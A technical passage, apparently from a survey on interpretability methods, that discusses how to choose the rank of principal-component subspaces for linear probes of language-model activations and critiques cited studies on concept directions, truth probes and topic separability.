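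In the example, the result depends on how the first direction is aligned with the coordinates. Suppose there are 1000 items and 101 coordinates. If the direction is spread evenly over the coordinates, each has a variance of 0.99, the largest eigenvalue after shuffling is about 1.7, and the rule keeps one direction. If the direction is a single outlier coordinate, shuffling leaves its variance of 90 in place, and the rule keeps no directions. This may be useful when outliers are a nuisance, but it also makes k depend on the choice of axes, and the residual stream has no natural axes. After a rotation onto the principal components, the columns are uncorrelated and parallel analysis always keeps zero directions.

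A large first direction can also make parallel analysis miss smaller ones, which Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Suppose one of the hundred small eigenvalues is 1 instead of 0.1, because animals and tools differ along that direction. Parallel analysis discards it, even though it is ten times larger than the others, because it falls below the comparison value of 1.7. That value is so high only because the first direction adds variance to every coordinate. This agrees with a proof by Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, that in certain high-dimensional models the method reliably selects large components but not smaller ones.

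Dobriban and Owen's remedy is to subtract each accepted direction before testing the next. In the example, this lowers the comparison value to about 0.19, so the second direction passes. However, Dobriban and Owen believe that the method kept too many directions on one human genetic dataset until they raised the threshold. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) argues that even the improved versions remain sensitive to large signals.

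### The Gavish–Donoho threshold

Gavish and Donoho start from a different goal. They model the data as Y = X + σZ, where X is an unknown low-rank matrix and the entries of Z are independent noise with variance 1, and look for the cutoff that brings the truncated SVD of Y closest to X. For a square matrix with n rows, the best cutoff is (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.31√n σ. If σ is unknown, it is 2.858 times the median singular value. For other shapes, with β the shorter side divided by the longer, the multiplier of the median is approximately

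0.56β³ − 0.95β² + 1.82β + 1.43

With 1000 items and 101 coordinates, β is 0.101 and the multiplier is 1.60. The large singular value in the example is 30 times the median, so the rule keeps one direction.

The cutoff is higher than the edge of the noise, which is at 2√n σ for a square matrix. Directions just above the edge are real, but they are estimated so poorly that including them adds more error than it removes. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) gives a simulated example in which the signal has rank 4 but the best reconstruction keeps three directions. It suggests that parallel analysis may be preferable for counting significant directions.

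The larger problem for probing is that the rule assumes white noise, meaning independent entries of equal variance. A model computes nearly the same activation each time it processes the same prompt, so there is hardly any random noise in the usual sense. The variation not due to the category comes from other information, such as the words and the sentence, which affects many coordinates together and some far more than others. If the eigenvalues fell as 1/i and the data contained no noise, the rule would still keep 61 directions of a 1000 × 1000 matrix and 244 of a 4000 × 4000 one. With this spectrum it always keeps about a sixteenth of the directions, so k depends only on the size of the matrix.

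ScreeNOT does not require the noise to be white. The researcher supplies the singular values, the matrix size and a loose upper bound on the rank, and the procedure infers the noise from the singular values whose index exceeds that bound. But it still assumes that the signal has low rank, and a smoothly declining spectrum gives little reason to think it does.

The table applies all the rules to the example, assuming 1000 items, 101 coordinates and a first direction spread evenly over the coordinates.

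| Rule | Full spectrum | Without the first direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of variance | 1 | 90 |
| 95% of variance | 51 | 95 |
| Elbow | 1 | No elbow |
| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 59 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 2.2 | 100 |
| Parallel analysis | 1 | 0 |
| Gavish–Donoho | 1 | 0 |

The answers of 100 and 0 in the right-hand column are both correct, because the remaining variance is spread over a hundred directions and none of them stands out. A researcher can't tell from either fact whether animals and tools separate in those directions.

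### Sweeping k

Because none of these rules uses the categories, many researchers also measure how probe accuracy changes with k. They compute the SVD once on the training items, fit a probe on the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on directions, and test each probe on held-out items. If they report the whole curve, they don't have to defend a single value of k. Accuracy that rises only at large k means that the category depends on directions with little variance, while accuracy that rises and then falls suggests that the probe overfits at large k.

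A researcher who wants a single number from the curve has to choose a tolerance. Suppose a probe scores 88% with 4 directions, 91% with 8, 92% with 16 and 93% on the full activation. The smallest sufficient rank is 4 at a tolerance of 5 points, 8 at 2 points and 16 at 1 point.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) checks a fixed choice of k with a sweep. Kazei tests whether activations recorded before a model begins its answer predict if it will refuse a question or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). Because the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has d = 2048 and there are only 784 questions, Kazei limits overfitting by standardising the coordinates and keeping 16 principal components before fitting a logistic regression at each layer. At the best layer, the probe distinguishes refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 73.2%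 for always guessing "wrong" and 82.0% for the best classifier that uses only the question. With only two components, accuracy is 86.9%.

Kazei repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components, and the peak accuracy for each distinction tested stayed within a 5-point range. This is good evidence that the separation of refusals from wrong answers doesn't depend on the choice of 16 components. The evidence is weaker for the study's smaller effects. For example, when the probe predicts whether an answer will be correct, it beats the best question-based classifier by only 2.4 points, and a change of up to 5 points could remove that margin or triple it. Accuracy at any particular layer could also vary by more than 5 points, because the range covers only the best layer for each number of components, and that layer may differ.

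A flat curve also doesn't mean that a few components contain everything relevant to the category. Kazei examined a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many separate features. Adding enough of this direction to the activation made the model favour a refusal opening on all 30 tested questions that it had previously answered wrongly. Sixteen components were enough to predict refusals, but no direction in their subspace had a cosine above 0.37 with the autoencoder direction, so at most 14% of that direction's squared length lay inside the subspace.

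### A rank of 150 to 250 for concept hierarchies

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) report a much higher number in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied relations such as Osaka being part of Japan in four models with d between 3072 and 5120, and concluded that hierarchical information occupies a subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. They did not get this figure from an SVD of activations.

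For each relation, Sakata and colleagues approximate how the model gets from the child's activation at one layer ("Osaka") to the parent's at a later layer ("Japan"). The approximation is a matrix W, which they obtain by averaging the derivatives of the model's computation over eight examples. They then decompose W = USVᵀ, keep the k largest singular values and invert the map:

W† = Σ (1/sᵢ) vᵢuᵢᵀ, for i from 1 to k

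Subtracting a constant term from the parent's activation and then applying W† gives a vector in the space of child activations that represents "part of Japan". One test assigns each child to the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation. Another adds and subtracts these vectors to see whether the model's prediction changes from one parent to the other. Sakata and colleagues tried a range of values for k and looked for the highest average of the two tests' scores over five domains, including places, people and organisms. For the four models, they selected 128, 160, 192 and 256, or about 4% to 5% of d.

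The peak comes partly from inverting W. If k is too small, W† loses part of the relation. If k is too large, computing W† involves dividing by very small singular values, so an error along a direction with s = 0.01 grows a hundredfold. With only eight examples, W probably contains substantial error, and more examples might move the peak.

The categories can separate in far fewer than k dimensions. The top level of the place hierarchy has five regions, so the test compares each activation with five vectors, which span at most five dimensions whatever the value of k. A k of 150 to 250 is therefore compatible with studies that separate a handful of categories in a few principal components.

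### What to report with a rank

A rank depends on the data set, the method and the tolerance, so a study should report all three. For the data, it should give the number of items, how varied the prompts were, and which layer and token the activations came from. For the method, it should name the matrix, any centring or rescaling, and the rule with its formula, since "effective rank" could mean 1, 2.2, 59 or 101 in the example. If the rank comes from probe accuracy, the study should also state the kind of probe, the score, the tolerance and how the researcher chose the final k. Choosing k on the test items makes the score too high, as a later section explains.

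Publishing the spectrum and the accuracy curve lets readers apply a different rule. Repeating the calculation on a random half of the items also helps. If a participation ratio falls from 67 to 50 when the number of items falls from 200 to 100, the sample size is limiting it, and the true value is near 100 according to the approximation by Chun and colleagues.

The result "the category occupies eight dimensions" is incomplete without details such as these: a logistic probe on the first eight principal components of 600 centred last-token activations at layer 14 has held-out accuracy within 2 percentage points of a probe on the full activation.

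## Whether categories lie in high-variance or low-variance directions

Keeping the top k directions makes sense for probing only if the category is among the largest sources of variance in the activations. Statisticians have long disagreed about the same assumption in regression, where researchers often replace the predictors with their first few principal components. According to R-bloggers' *Principal Components Regression, Pt.1*, Mosteller and Tukey defended the practice in 1977, apparently because they thought nature "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called it a misconception that components with small eigenvalues are rarely useful. He gave four examples, three of them from published work, in which such components mattered as much as those with large eigenvalues.

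The variance along a direction depends on the absolute size of the differences between items, but a probe's accuracy depends on the gap between category averages relative to the spread within each category. Suppose animals and tools are equally common and differ along two directions, A and B. Along A, the category averages are 1 unit apart and the items in each category have a standard deviation of 3. Along B, the averages are 0.3 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1. A holds 99.6% of the variance, so a rank-1 projection chosen to maximize variance keeps A. If the items are normally distributed, a threshold on A labels 57% of them correctly, while a threshold on B labels 93% correctly.

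### Concepts in the tail of the unembedding matrix

The broadest evidence for low-variance directions comes from Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, who started with a different question. They wanted to transfer concept directions from one language to another, and expected this to work better in coordinates derived from the unembedding matrix. For each language they computed

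Σ = (1/n) Σ_w γ(w)γ(w)ᵀ + λI

where γ(w) is the matrix's row for token w, the sum runs over the n tokens of that language, and λ is a small constant. They then rescaled activations along the eigenvectors of Σ before rotating one language's space onto the other's. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues but replaced the eigenvectors with a random orthogonal basis. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real basis beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the random basis did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95). The eigenvectors therefore gave no measurable advantage. This matched-spectrum test concerns transfer between languages, so it doesn't show where concepts lie, but it left the researchers with eigenvectors for 17 models.

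They next examined how 27 concepts are distributed along those eigenvectors. Each concept is a set of word pairs. Ten concepts are verb forms, seven are semantic contrasts such as male and female, six are grammatical contrasts in nouns and adjectives, and four are pairs of languages. The main concept direction v is the average difference between the final-layer activations of the two words in each pair, with each word run through the model on its own. The energy of v along eigenvector uᵢ is

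Eᵢ = (vᵀuᵢ)² / ‖v‖²

Let C(k) be the sum of the first k energies, and V(k) the share of the total variance in the first k eigenvalues. Acharya and colleagues plot C against V and take the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, which they call the Gini deviation. It is negative when the leading directions hold a smaller share of the concept's energy than of the total variance. The average over concepts was negative in all 17 models, ranging from −0.076 to −0.436, with a mean of −0.282. Semantic contrasts and verb forms did not differ significantly.

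Zero is the wrong baseline for this measure, however, because a direction with equal energy along every eigenvector can have a negative deviation. With eigenvalues of 7, 1, 1 and 1, and straight lines joining the points of the curve, such a direction has a deviation of −0.225. A direction entirely along the first eigenvector has a deviation of 0.15, and one entirely along the last has −0.45. For nine Qwen models, Acharya and colleagues report an average deviation of −0.18 for random directions and −0.31 for concepts. More than half of the concepts' average deviation would therefore arise even if they were not concentrated in the tail, but their deviation is more negative than the random value in all nine models.

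For all 17 models, the paper also gives the share of variance at which a direction reaches half of its energy. The mean is 92.6% for concepts and 75.8% for random directions, but three models don't fit this pattern. The two values are almost equal in the two Llama 3.2 models. In OLMoE, concepts reach half their energy earlier than random directions (62.0% against 73.6%), so they have more of their energy in the leading directions.

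### Checking the extraction method

The subtraction within each word pair may well cancel large components along the leading eigenvectors. Acharya and colleagues recognised that this alone could produce their result and tried two methods that don't subtract. First, they used the directions of the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the words of a pair. The deviations were between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models. They also trained logistic probes on the activations and used the weight vectors as directions, which gave −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. Random directions in Qwen2.5-3B gave −0.175, so the probe result for that model is hardly evidence of a preference for the tail. In a third model, Gemma-2-9b, the probes scored 50% on 25 of the 27 concepts, and the researchers excluded it.

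Outlier coordinates could explain some of the most extreme results. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM2, concepts have half their energy in eigenvectors that together hold about 0.05% of the variance or less. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes work by Cancedda (2024), who concluded that the bottom 5% of the unembedding's directions mainly support attention sinks. These are tokens, usually the first in the text, on which many attention heads concentrate. Massive activations also tend to appear at these tokens. If a model adds no start token, a word run on its own comes first, so the difference between two words may partly reflect the size of a massive activation. Putting a fixed phrase before every word would test this.

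### The unembedding's tail is not the activations' tail

The study's main limitation for subspace probing is its choice of spectrum. An eigenvalue of Σ measures how strongly a direction affects the token scores, not how much activations vary along it. In principle, the direction along which activations vary most could have no effect on the token scores, in which case it would come first in an SVD of the activations and last in the unembedding's spectrum. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* cites evidence that the activations' principal directions overlap with singular vectors at either end of a spectrum, where the spectrum departs from what random-matrix theory predicts.

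Acharya and colleagues leave activation spectra for later work, but warn that methods focused on the top principal components risk missing concepts. Their data don't establish this for principal components of activations. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of vectors. When they built concept directions from rows of the unembedding matrix instead of activations, the deviation became positive in all four models they tested (0.05 to 0.10), while differences between random pairs of tokens had negative deviations.

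### Grammar as an explanation

Acharya and colleagues suggest that concepts lie outside the leading directions because grammar occupies them. To test this, they projected activations from 500 English sentences onto the top 10% or bottom 10% of eigenvectors and trained probes to identify 13 parts of speech. Probes on the top 10% were more accurate in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 62.8% with the top directions, 57.6% with the bottom ones, 58.4% with a random subspace of the same size and 83.5% with the full activation. The differences between top and bottom are small, so grammar seems to be spread over the whole spectrum, with slightly more in the top directions.

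The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the bottom directions did better by 1.9 and 1.4 points. They still did better when the researchers used 5% or 20% of the directions. On Chinese text, the bottom directions also did better in Qwen3-4B, which had matched most of the other models in English.

In a second experiment, called split injection, they divided each concept direction into its top, middle and bottom parts and added one part at a time to the activations at four layers. On ten Wikipedia passages, they measured how much this raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Gemma-2-2b, the top part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 383% and 223%. Llama-3.2-3B also showed more damage from the top part, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B did not. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top and bottom parts raised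 perplexity by 11% and 13% at one strength, and by 82% and 197,000% at twice that strength.

The researchers chose which strengths to emphasise after seeing all the results, and this choice affects the comparison. Doubling the strength in Llama-3.1-8B gave average increases of 230% for the top part and 90,000% for the bottom. The Qwen 2.5 exceptions also don't fit the explanation well. Their concept directions are at least as far into the tail as those of most other models, with deviations from −0.27 to −0.40, but the two models that the researchers probed for grammar don't keep more grammatical information at the top.

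### Evidence from principal components of activations

*Fresh in memory* (2025) studies a model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another, and finds that a linear probe on the activations can identify which dataset the model saw more recently. The two groups overlap completely on the first two principal components, and the paper concludes that the signal lies in low-variance directions. But the first component holds less than 7% of the variance and the second less than 6%, so a signal could be absent from both and still be prominent in the third or the tenth.

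Broad subjects appear to lie in higher-variance directions than their subfields do. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) applies the SVD to activations for abstracts and reports that leading components capture whether a passage is broadly about physics. Passages with extreme values on lower components contained the vocabulary of subfields such as condensed matter. The second finding is based on manual inspection, but physics and biology plausibly separate in fewer components than two branches of physics do.

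In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a low-rank subspace with probes on the full activation, using Twitter and Reddit questions that annotators had labelled rhetorical or informational. Their simplest probe projects each question's activation onto the difference between the average activations of the two categories. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random rhetorical question above a random informational one. Reducing the activations to 64 principal components changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point across models and layers.

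This shows that a mean-difference probe loses little at rank 64, but such a probe makes poor use of low-variance directions anyway. In the example with directions A and B, its AUROC is 59.3% on A alone and 60.1% on both, so dropping B lowers it by less than one point. The best linear probe on both divides the mean difference along each direction by the variance there and reaches 98.4%. Yao and colleagues also trained logistic and support-vector probes, which adjust their weights in this way, but they compared rank 64 with the full activation only for the mean-difference probe. They justify using 64 components for the trained probes by noting that the 64th explains well below 1% of the variance. But the remaining components could still explain a lot together, since a thousand components at 0.05% each would explain half of the variance.

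### One category across nine tasks

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how much the variance along the direction for a single distinction depends on the items. They trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in nine tasks and took each probe's weight vector as the truth direction. For seven of the tasks, the table gives the share of variance along that direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the largest share along any direction orthogonal to it.

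| Statements | Truth direction | Largest orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| One city fact | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated city fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Count over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Count over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

Testing only simple facts would suggest that truth is a high-variance feature, but testing only arithmetic would suggest the opposite. Probes can still be accurate when the truth direction has low variance. For counts over two cities, it holds only 3.3% of the variance, but the best probes have an AUROC of about 100%. "Low variance" here means low compared with the first few components, since even 0.5% is about 20 times the average share of a direction in a space with 4096 dimensions.

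### How the results can all hold

The studies used different items, decomposed different matrices and extracted directions in different ways, and each of these choices can change whether a category appears to lie in high-variance or low-variance directions. Poulis and colleagues demonstrate this for the items. A category also takes up a larger share of the variance when the prompts hold everything else constant, as the earlier results on averaging out sentences illustrate.

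The share of variance that a few components explain depends on what the matrix contains. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies PCA to language models' average activations for each of several hundred roles they played. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explain 70% of the variance among roles, but these components explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat responses. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, three components explain over 70% of the variance when the matrix contains words' positions on 32 semantic scales. When it contains the vectors of the scales themselves, three components explain just over 45% in a model with 3 billion parameters and just over 33% in one with 70 billion.

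The extraction method can affect the result even when the items and the matrix are the same. In the example with A and B, the difference between the category means is (1, 0.3), which has 92% of its energy along A. The weights of the best linear probe are proportional to (1/9, 30), with more than 99.9% of their energy along B. A study that reports where a concept lies should therefore state whether it measured the mean difference, which describes how the activations change between categories, or the probe's weights, which describe the best way to read the category. Regularisation that penalises large weights also moves a probe's direction towards A.

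### Skipping the first vectors

If a nuisance factor dominates the leading components, a researcher can drop the first j and keep components j + 1 to k. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-160M, a small language model. At the output of layer 4, the first component holds 93.3% of the variance and the second 0.7%, so a 90% variance threshold would keep only the first. In untrained copies of the model, the first component holds about 4% to 5%. Once the first component is removed from the trained model's activations, the second holds 11% of the remaining variance. After the model's final normalisation, the first component's share drops to 6%, so dropping components may not be necessary for normalised activations.

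The leading component can also reflect the form of a text. In a case study of LLaMA-7B-Chat, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the first component at selected layers made the model drop its usual response format and answer directly, while the second and third components affected how it drew a conclusion from its reasoning. A researcher probing for the subject of a question might reasonably skip a component that reflects response format.

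A researcher who skips a component assumes that it is a nuisance for the category being probed. For the joined city facts in the table, the leading components probably contain much of the truth direction, and skipping them would remove that part. A study should therefore report how well a probe does on the skipped components alone, because a good result would show that they contain information about the category.

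### Choosing a band further down

Some researchers compare bands across the whole spectrum. In a vision-language model, *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) decomposes the activations for 576 image patches and selects important patches using components 1–72, 73–144, 145–288 and 289–576 separately. In the paper's examples, the first two bands mostly select foreground objects, while the last two select patches scattered over the edges and background. The paper's preferred rank of 72 therefore excludes components 73–144, although they select much the same kind of patches as the first 72.

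A fair comparison of probes requires bands with the same number of directions, because a probe on 288 coordinates can fit far more labellings than one on 72. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training items also makes the comparison fairer. Without this scaling, a penalty on large weights would disadvantage the lower-variance band, whose smaller coordinates need larger weights.

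Lower bands also need more items. When neighbouring eigenvalues are close, a new sample can mix their singular vectors, even across the edge of the band. Before interpreting components 73–144, a researcher should compute them on two random halves of the data and check whether the two subspaces agree. As with k, the researcher should choose the edges of the band without looking at test accuracy.

Studies disagree on whether a tail band matters to the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues, who proposed reading false answers from the unembedding's trailing directions, reported that removing those directions left the model's top-ranked tokens in place. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* reports that removing the part of the normalised activation in the bottom 5% of directions left the top token unchanged in only 47% of documents,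 compared with 68% for random removals. A small singular value limits the effect per unit of activation, but the activation may be large along that direction.

### Scoring each vector by category

Rather than rely on rank order, a researcher can measure how much of the variance along each singular vector the categories explain. If z is the items' coordinate along one vector, the explained-variance score is

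η² = Σ_g p_g (m_g − m)² / Var(z)

where p_g is the fraction of items in category g, m_g is their average coordinate and m is the overall average. A score of 0 means that the category averages coincide, and a score of 1 that the items within each category do. In the example with A and B, the scores are 0.03 for A and 0.69 for B, so this method keeps B.

In *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used the score with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. To obtain directions for colour, they decomposed a matrix of text descriptions of colours and projected images onto its singular vectors. The leading vectors scored higher for colour than for shape, and the gap narrowed further down the ranking. That supports keeping the top vectors, but the matrix contained only descriptions of colour, so colour was likely to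 be its main source of variation. An SVD of activations for ordinary prompts doesn't start from data restricted to one category.

A vector with a high score for one category can also contain other information. When Wang and colleagues projected onto all the colour directions, a linear probe could identify which of ten shapes an image contained with 98% accuracy. The probe was still 66% accurate after they truncated the set of colour directions at the point where the curve of cumulative variance bends most, a computed version of the elbow rule, and also removed directions associated with other properties.

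Some principal components will score above zero whatever the labels. If N items span N − 1 dimensions after centring, which is the maximum, the scores of all N − 1 principal components add up to exactly C − 1 for C categories. With 60 such items and two categories, the 59 scores sum to 1 even for random labels, and the highest is then typically around 0.1. Researchers should therefore compare the scores with those from shuffled labels, or recompute them on new items.

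The other mistake is to discard vectors because none of them scores highly. Suppose ten principal components each have a score of 0.09 for two equally common categories. If the items in each category are normally distributed, the best threshold on any one component labels about 62% correctly. Because principal components are uncorrelated, their scores add up to 0.9, and a linear probe on all ten would label 99.9% correctly. Keeping only vectors with scores above 0.1 would discard all ten, so a probe on the combined vectors is the better test.

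Selecting vectors by score uses the category labels, so the researcher must do it on the training items. This selection also changes what a good result means, as the table shows.

| Choice | Uses category labels? | What a high held-out score supports | What a low score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k | No, if k is fixed in advance | The category is readable from the main variation among these items | A category further down the spectrum |
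| Skip the first j | No, if j is fixed in advance | The category is readable without the dominant components | A category that was itself dominant |
| Middle or tail band | No, if the edges are fixed in advance | The category is readable outside the main variation | A category whose directions the sample was too small to estimate |
| Highest η² | Yes | Some of the singular vectors separate these categories | A difference spread thinly over many vectors |

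## Fitting the probe and choosing its baselines

After choosing directions and a rank, a researcher can fit a probe to the projected activations. A researcher can also skip the SVD and let the probe learn k directions from the labels. Studies describe both results as accuracy "at rank k", but a high score is weaker evidence when the labels determined the directions.

### Projecting first or limiting the probe's rank

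Yao and colleagues project the activations onto 64 principal components before fitting the probe, and they compute those components from the training questions only. A probe's weight vector w in these coordinates corresponds to Vₖw in the original space, and with the right offset both give every question the same score. Researchers need this conversion to compare probes from data sets with different principal components.

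A rank-constrained probe learns the directions as well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write its weight matrix as a product:

W = LR

For C categories, R is a k × d matrix that picks out k directions, and L is a C × k matrix that turns the k coordinates into scores. Training adjusts both. With 45 categories, d = 4096 and k = 10, this probe has 41,455 fitted parameters, including the offsets, compared with 495 for a probe on ten fixed directions.

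Limiting the rank of a linear probe has no effect when there are only two categories, because the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, which a single weight vector determines. A "rank-1" probe for animals and tools still has 4097 fitted parameters. With C categories, a linear probe never needs a rank above C − 1.

Hernandez and Andreas used rank-constrained probes to find how few dimensions hold grammatical information in BERT and in ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks. They tried every rank from 1 to 32, then 64 and successive doublings. At each rank, they trained a projection together with a small neural network that took the projected activation as input. The table shows the part-of-speech result from the first section alongside the results for their other two tasks, all at layer 8 of BERT and with the same tolerance of 5 percentage points.

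| Task | Accuracy and rank | Control accuracy and rank | Linear probe, full activation | Linear probe, same low rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 88%, rank 7 | 75%, rank 256 | 91% | 87% |
| Type of grammatical relation between two words (45 labels) | 90%, rank 5 | 25%, rank 64 | 92% | 89% |
| Which word another word depends on | 81%, rank 13 | 71%, rank 12 | 80% | 75% |

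The linear probes lose only 3 to 5 points at the low rank, so most of this information is linear. But in the last row, the control task needs no more dimensions than the real one. At layer 1, the control probe did better with fewer dimensions (80% at rank 9, against 71% at rank 17). Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control is too easy because it has only three labels.

A low rank also means little when accuracy is low. At BERT's last layer, the control for types of relation needed only 24 dimensions, but its accuracy was 20%. The criterion compares each probe with the best one for the same task, and the best probe for this control was also inaccurate.

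*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova et al., 2021) presents software that replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It adds λ times the sum of W's singular values to the training loss, which pushes the smaller singular values towards zero. The penalty depends on the scale of the activations, because dividing them all by 10 requires weights ten times larger to give the same scores. A researcher who uses one λ for several layers should therefore standardise the activations first.

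### Selecting individual coordinates

Intrinsic probing restricts the probe to a few of the d original coordinates. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, estimate that choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates one at a time would mean training about 38,400 neural networks. To avoid this, they model each category's activations as a multivariate normal. The parameters for any subset of coordinates are the matching entries of the full mean and covariance matrix, so a single fit covers every subset. They fit the distributions on training data, select coordinates on validation data and measure performance on test data.

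Across 36 languages, about 35 coordinates of BERT's last layer were enough to probe for an attribute such as tense or number, and adding more helped little. For fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, about 10 were enough. When Hernandez and Andreas removed BERT's coordinates one by one, their part-of-speech probe needed more than half of the 768. But that probe had to distinguish 45 tags instead of the few values of one attribute. They also kept it frozen during the removal, and a refitted probe might have needed fewer coordinates.

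The number of coordinates a probe uses isn't comparable with the rank of a subspace. A category direction spread evenly over 4096 coordinates spans a subspace of rank one, but no small set of coordinates contains most of it. Intrinsic probing is therefore better suited to the hidden units of an MLP than to the residual stream, since each hidden unit passes through a nonlinearity separately.

### Centroids, logistic regression and separation scores

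The nearest-average probe from the first section, usually called nearest centroid, estimates only one average per category, so it works with few items. Like the mean-difference probe, it doesn't account for how far items spread along each direction. In the example with directions A and B, it labels 57% of items correctly, compared with 93% for logistic regression with enough data. Standardising both coordinates first also raises nearest centroid to 93%, though this helps less when coordinates are strongly correlated within categories.

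*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares nearest-centroid and logistic regression classifiers on texts expressing ten emotions. Nearest centroid scored 52.1% on held-out texts, and logistic regression scored 63.6%. Logistic regression still scored 58.7% when trained on a quarter of the training texts (80 per emotion). Nearest centroid makes most sense when each category has a dozen items, or as a check that a result doesn't depend on fitted weights.

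A separation score measures how far apart two categories are without using a classifier. One version divides the squared distance between the two category averages by the average squared distance of items from their own category's average. It helps to rank two layers when probes at both reach 100% accuracy, and it is also useful when there are too few items for a test set. Even when the categories don't really differ, the score averages about 2/(n − 1) with n items per category, or 0.4 for six animals and six tools, so researchers should compare it with scores from shuffled labels. It also shares the weakness of nearest centroid, and is only 0.12 in the example with A and B.

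Whichever classifier a study uses, related items must stay on the same side of the split. *Beyond Accuracy* uses eleven translations of each of 250 mathematics problems. It divides the problems into five folds and keeps all translations of a problem together, so each test fold contains 50 problems and 550 activations. Studies should also compare the probe's accuracy with the share of items in the largest category. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe scored just over 65% on Latin, about what it would score by always guessing the most common value.

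### How many points a plane can split

In three dimensions, a plane can separate four points however they are split into two groups, provided that the points don't all lie in one plane. In k dimensions, a hyperplane can do the same for k + 1 points in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in one hyperplane. A linear probe can therefore fit any two-class labeling of 4097 such points at width 4096, but at rank 10 it is guaranteed to do so for only 11.

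The share of labellings that a plane can separate falls beyond k + 1 items and reaches one half at 2(k + 1), which is 22 items at rank 10 and 8194 at width 4096. Only about one labelling in 600 is separable with 40 items at rank 10, whereas about 98% are separable with 8000 items at width 4096.

The rank-10 figures apply only if the researcher chose the directions without using the labels. The rank-constrained probe for animals and tools fits its direction using the labels, so it can separate any 4097 items in a 4096-dimensional space, even though its weight matrix has rank 1.

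Imperfect scores on training items can mislead for the same reason. If a researcher fits a least-squares probe to N items with random labels, it labels a share of about

Φ(√(k/(N − k)))

of those same items correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 60 items at rank 10 this is 67%, although the labels have nothing to do with the activations.

### Separable topics in eleven models

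These counts help in judging *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, in which Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested whether scientific topics are linearly separable. They ran abstracts from six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics) through 11 open models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Mistral Small 3 (24 billion). At every layer, they recorded the last token's activation and fitted a support vector machine to each of the 15 pairs of fields. They penalized errors so heavily that the classifier approximates a hard-margin one, which looks for a hyperplane that separates the two fields without error.

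Saglam and colleagues excluded economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4000 abstracts, less than the width of some models. But the probability of perfect separation by chance depends on the total number of items in a pair. In a 4096-dimensional space, the two small fields would almost certainly have been separable from each other by chance, but not from a field with 20,000 abstracts. The pairs that the study kept contain between 31,324 and 40,000 items. Even in the widest model (d = 5120), the probability of chance separation falls to one half at 10,242 items, so it is practically zero for these pairs.

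All 15 pairs were perfectly separable at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the last three layers of Mistral Small 3. In four other models, every pair except computer science and electrical engineering was perfectly separable at the best layer. Perfect separability is a strict criterion, since one unusual abstract among 40,000 is enough to violate it. No pair was perfectly separable in the smallest GPT-2, although average accuracy was 96.7%.

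The appendix describes fitting the classifier to a set of items and then checking it for errors on the same items. It mentions no held-out abstracts for the topic pairs, so the accuracies appear to be training accuracies. This matters less for the perfectly separable pairs, because chance can't explain their separation, but their accuracies still don't show how well the same plane would classify new abstracts.

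Comparisons between models are less reliable, because part of the larger models' advantage could come from their width. On 40,000 items with random labels, the formula above gives a training accuracy of 56% for the smallest GPT-2 (width 768) and 65% for Mistral (width 5120). It would be fairer to compare held-out accuracy after projecting every model onto the same number of components.

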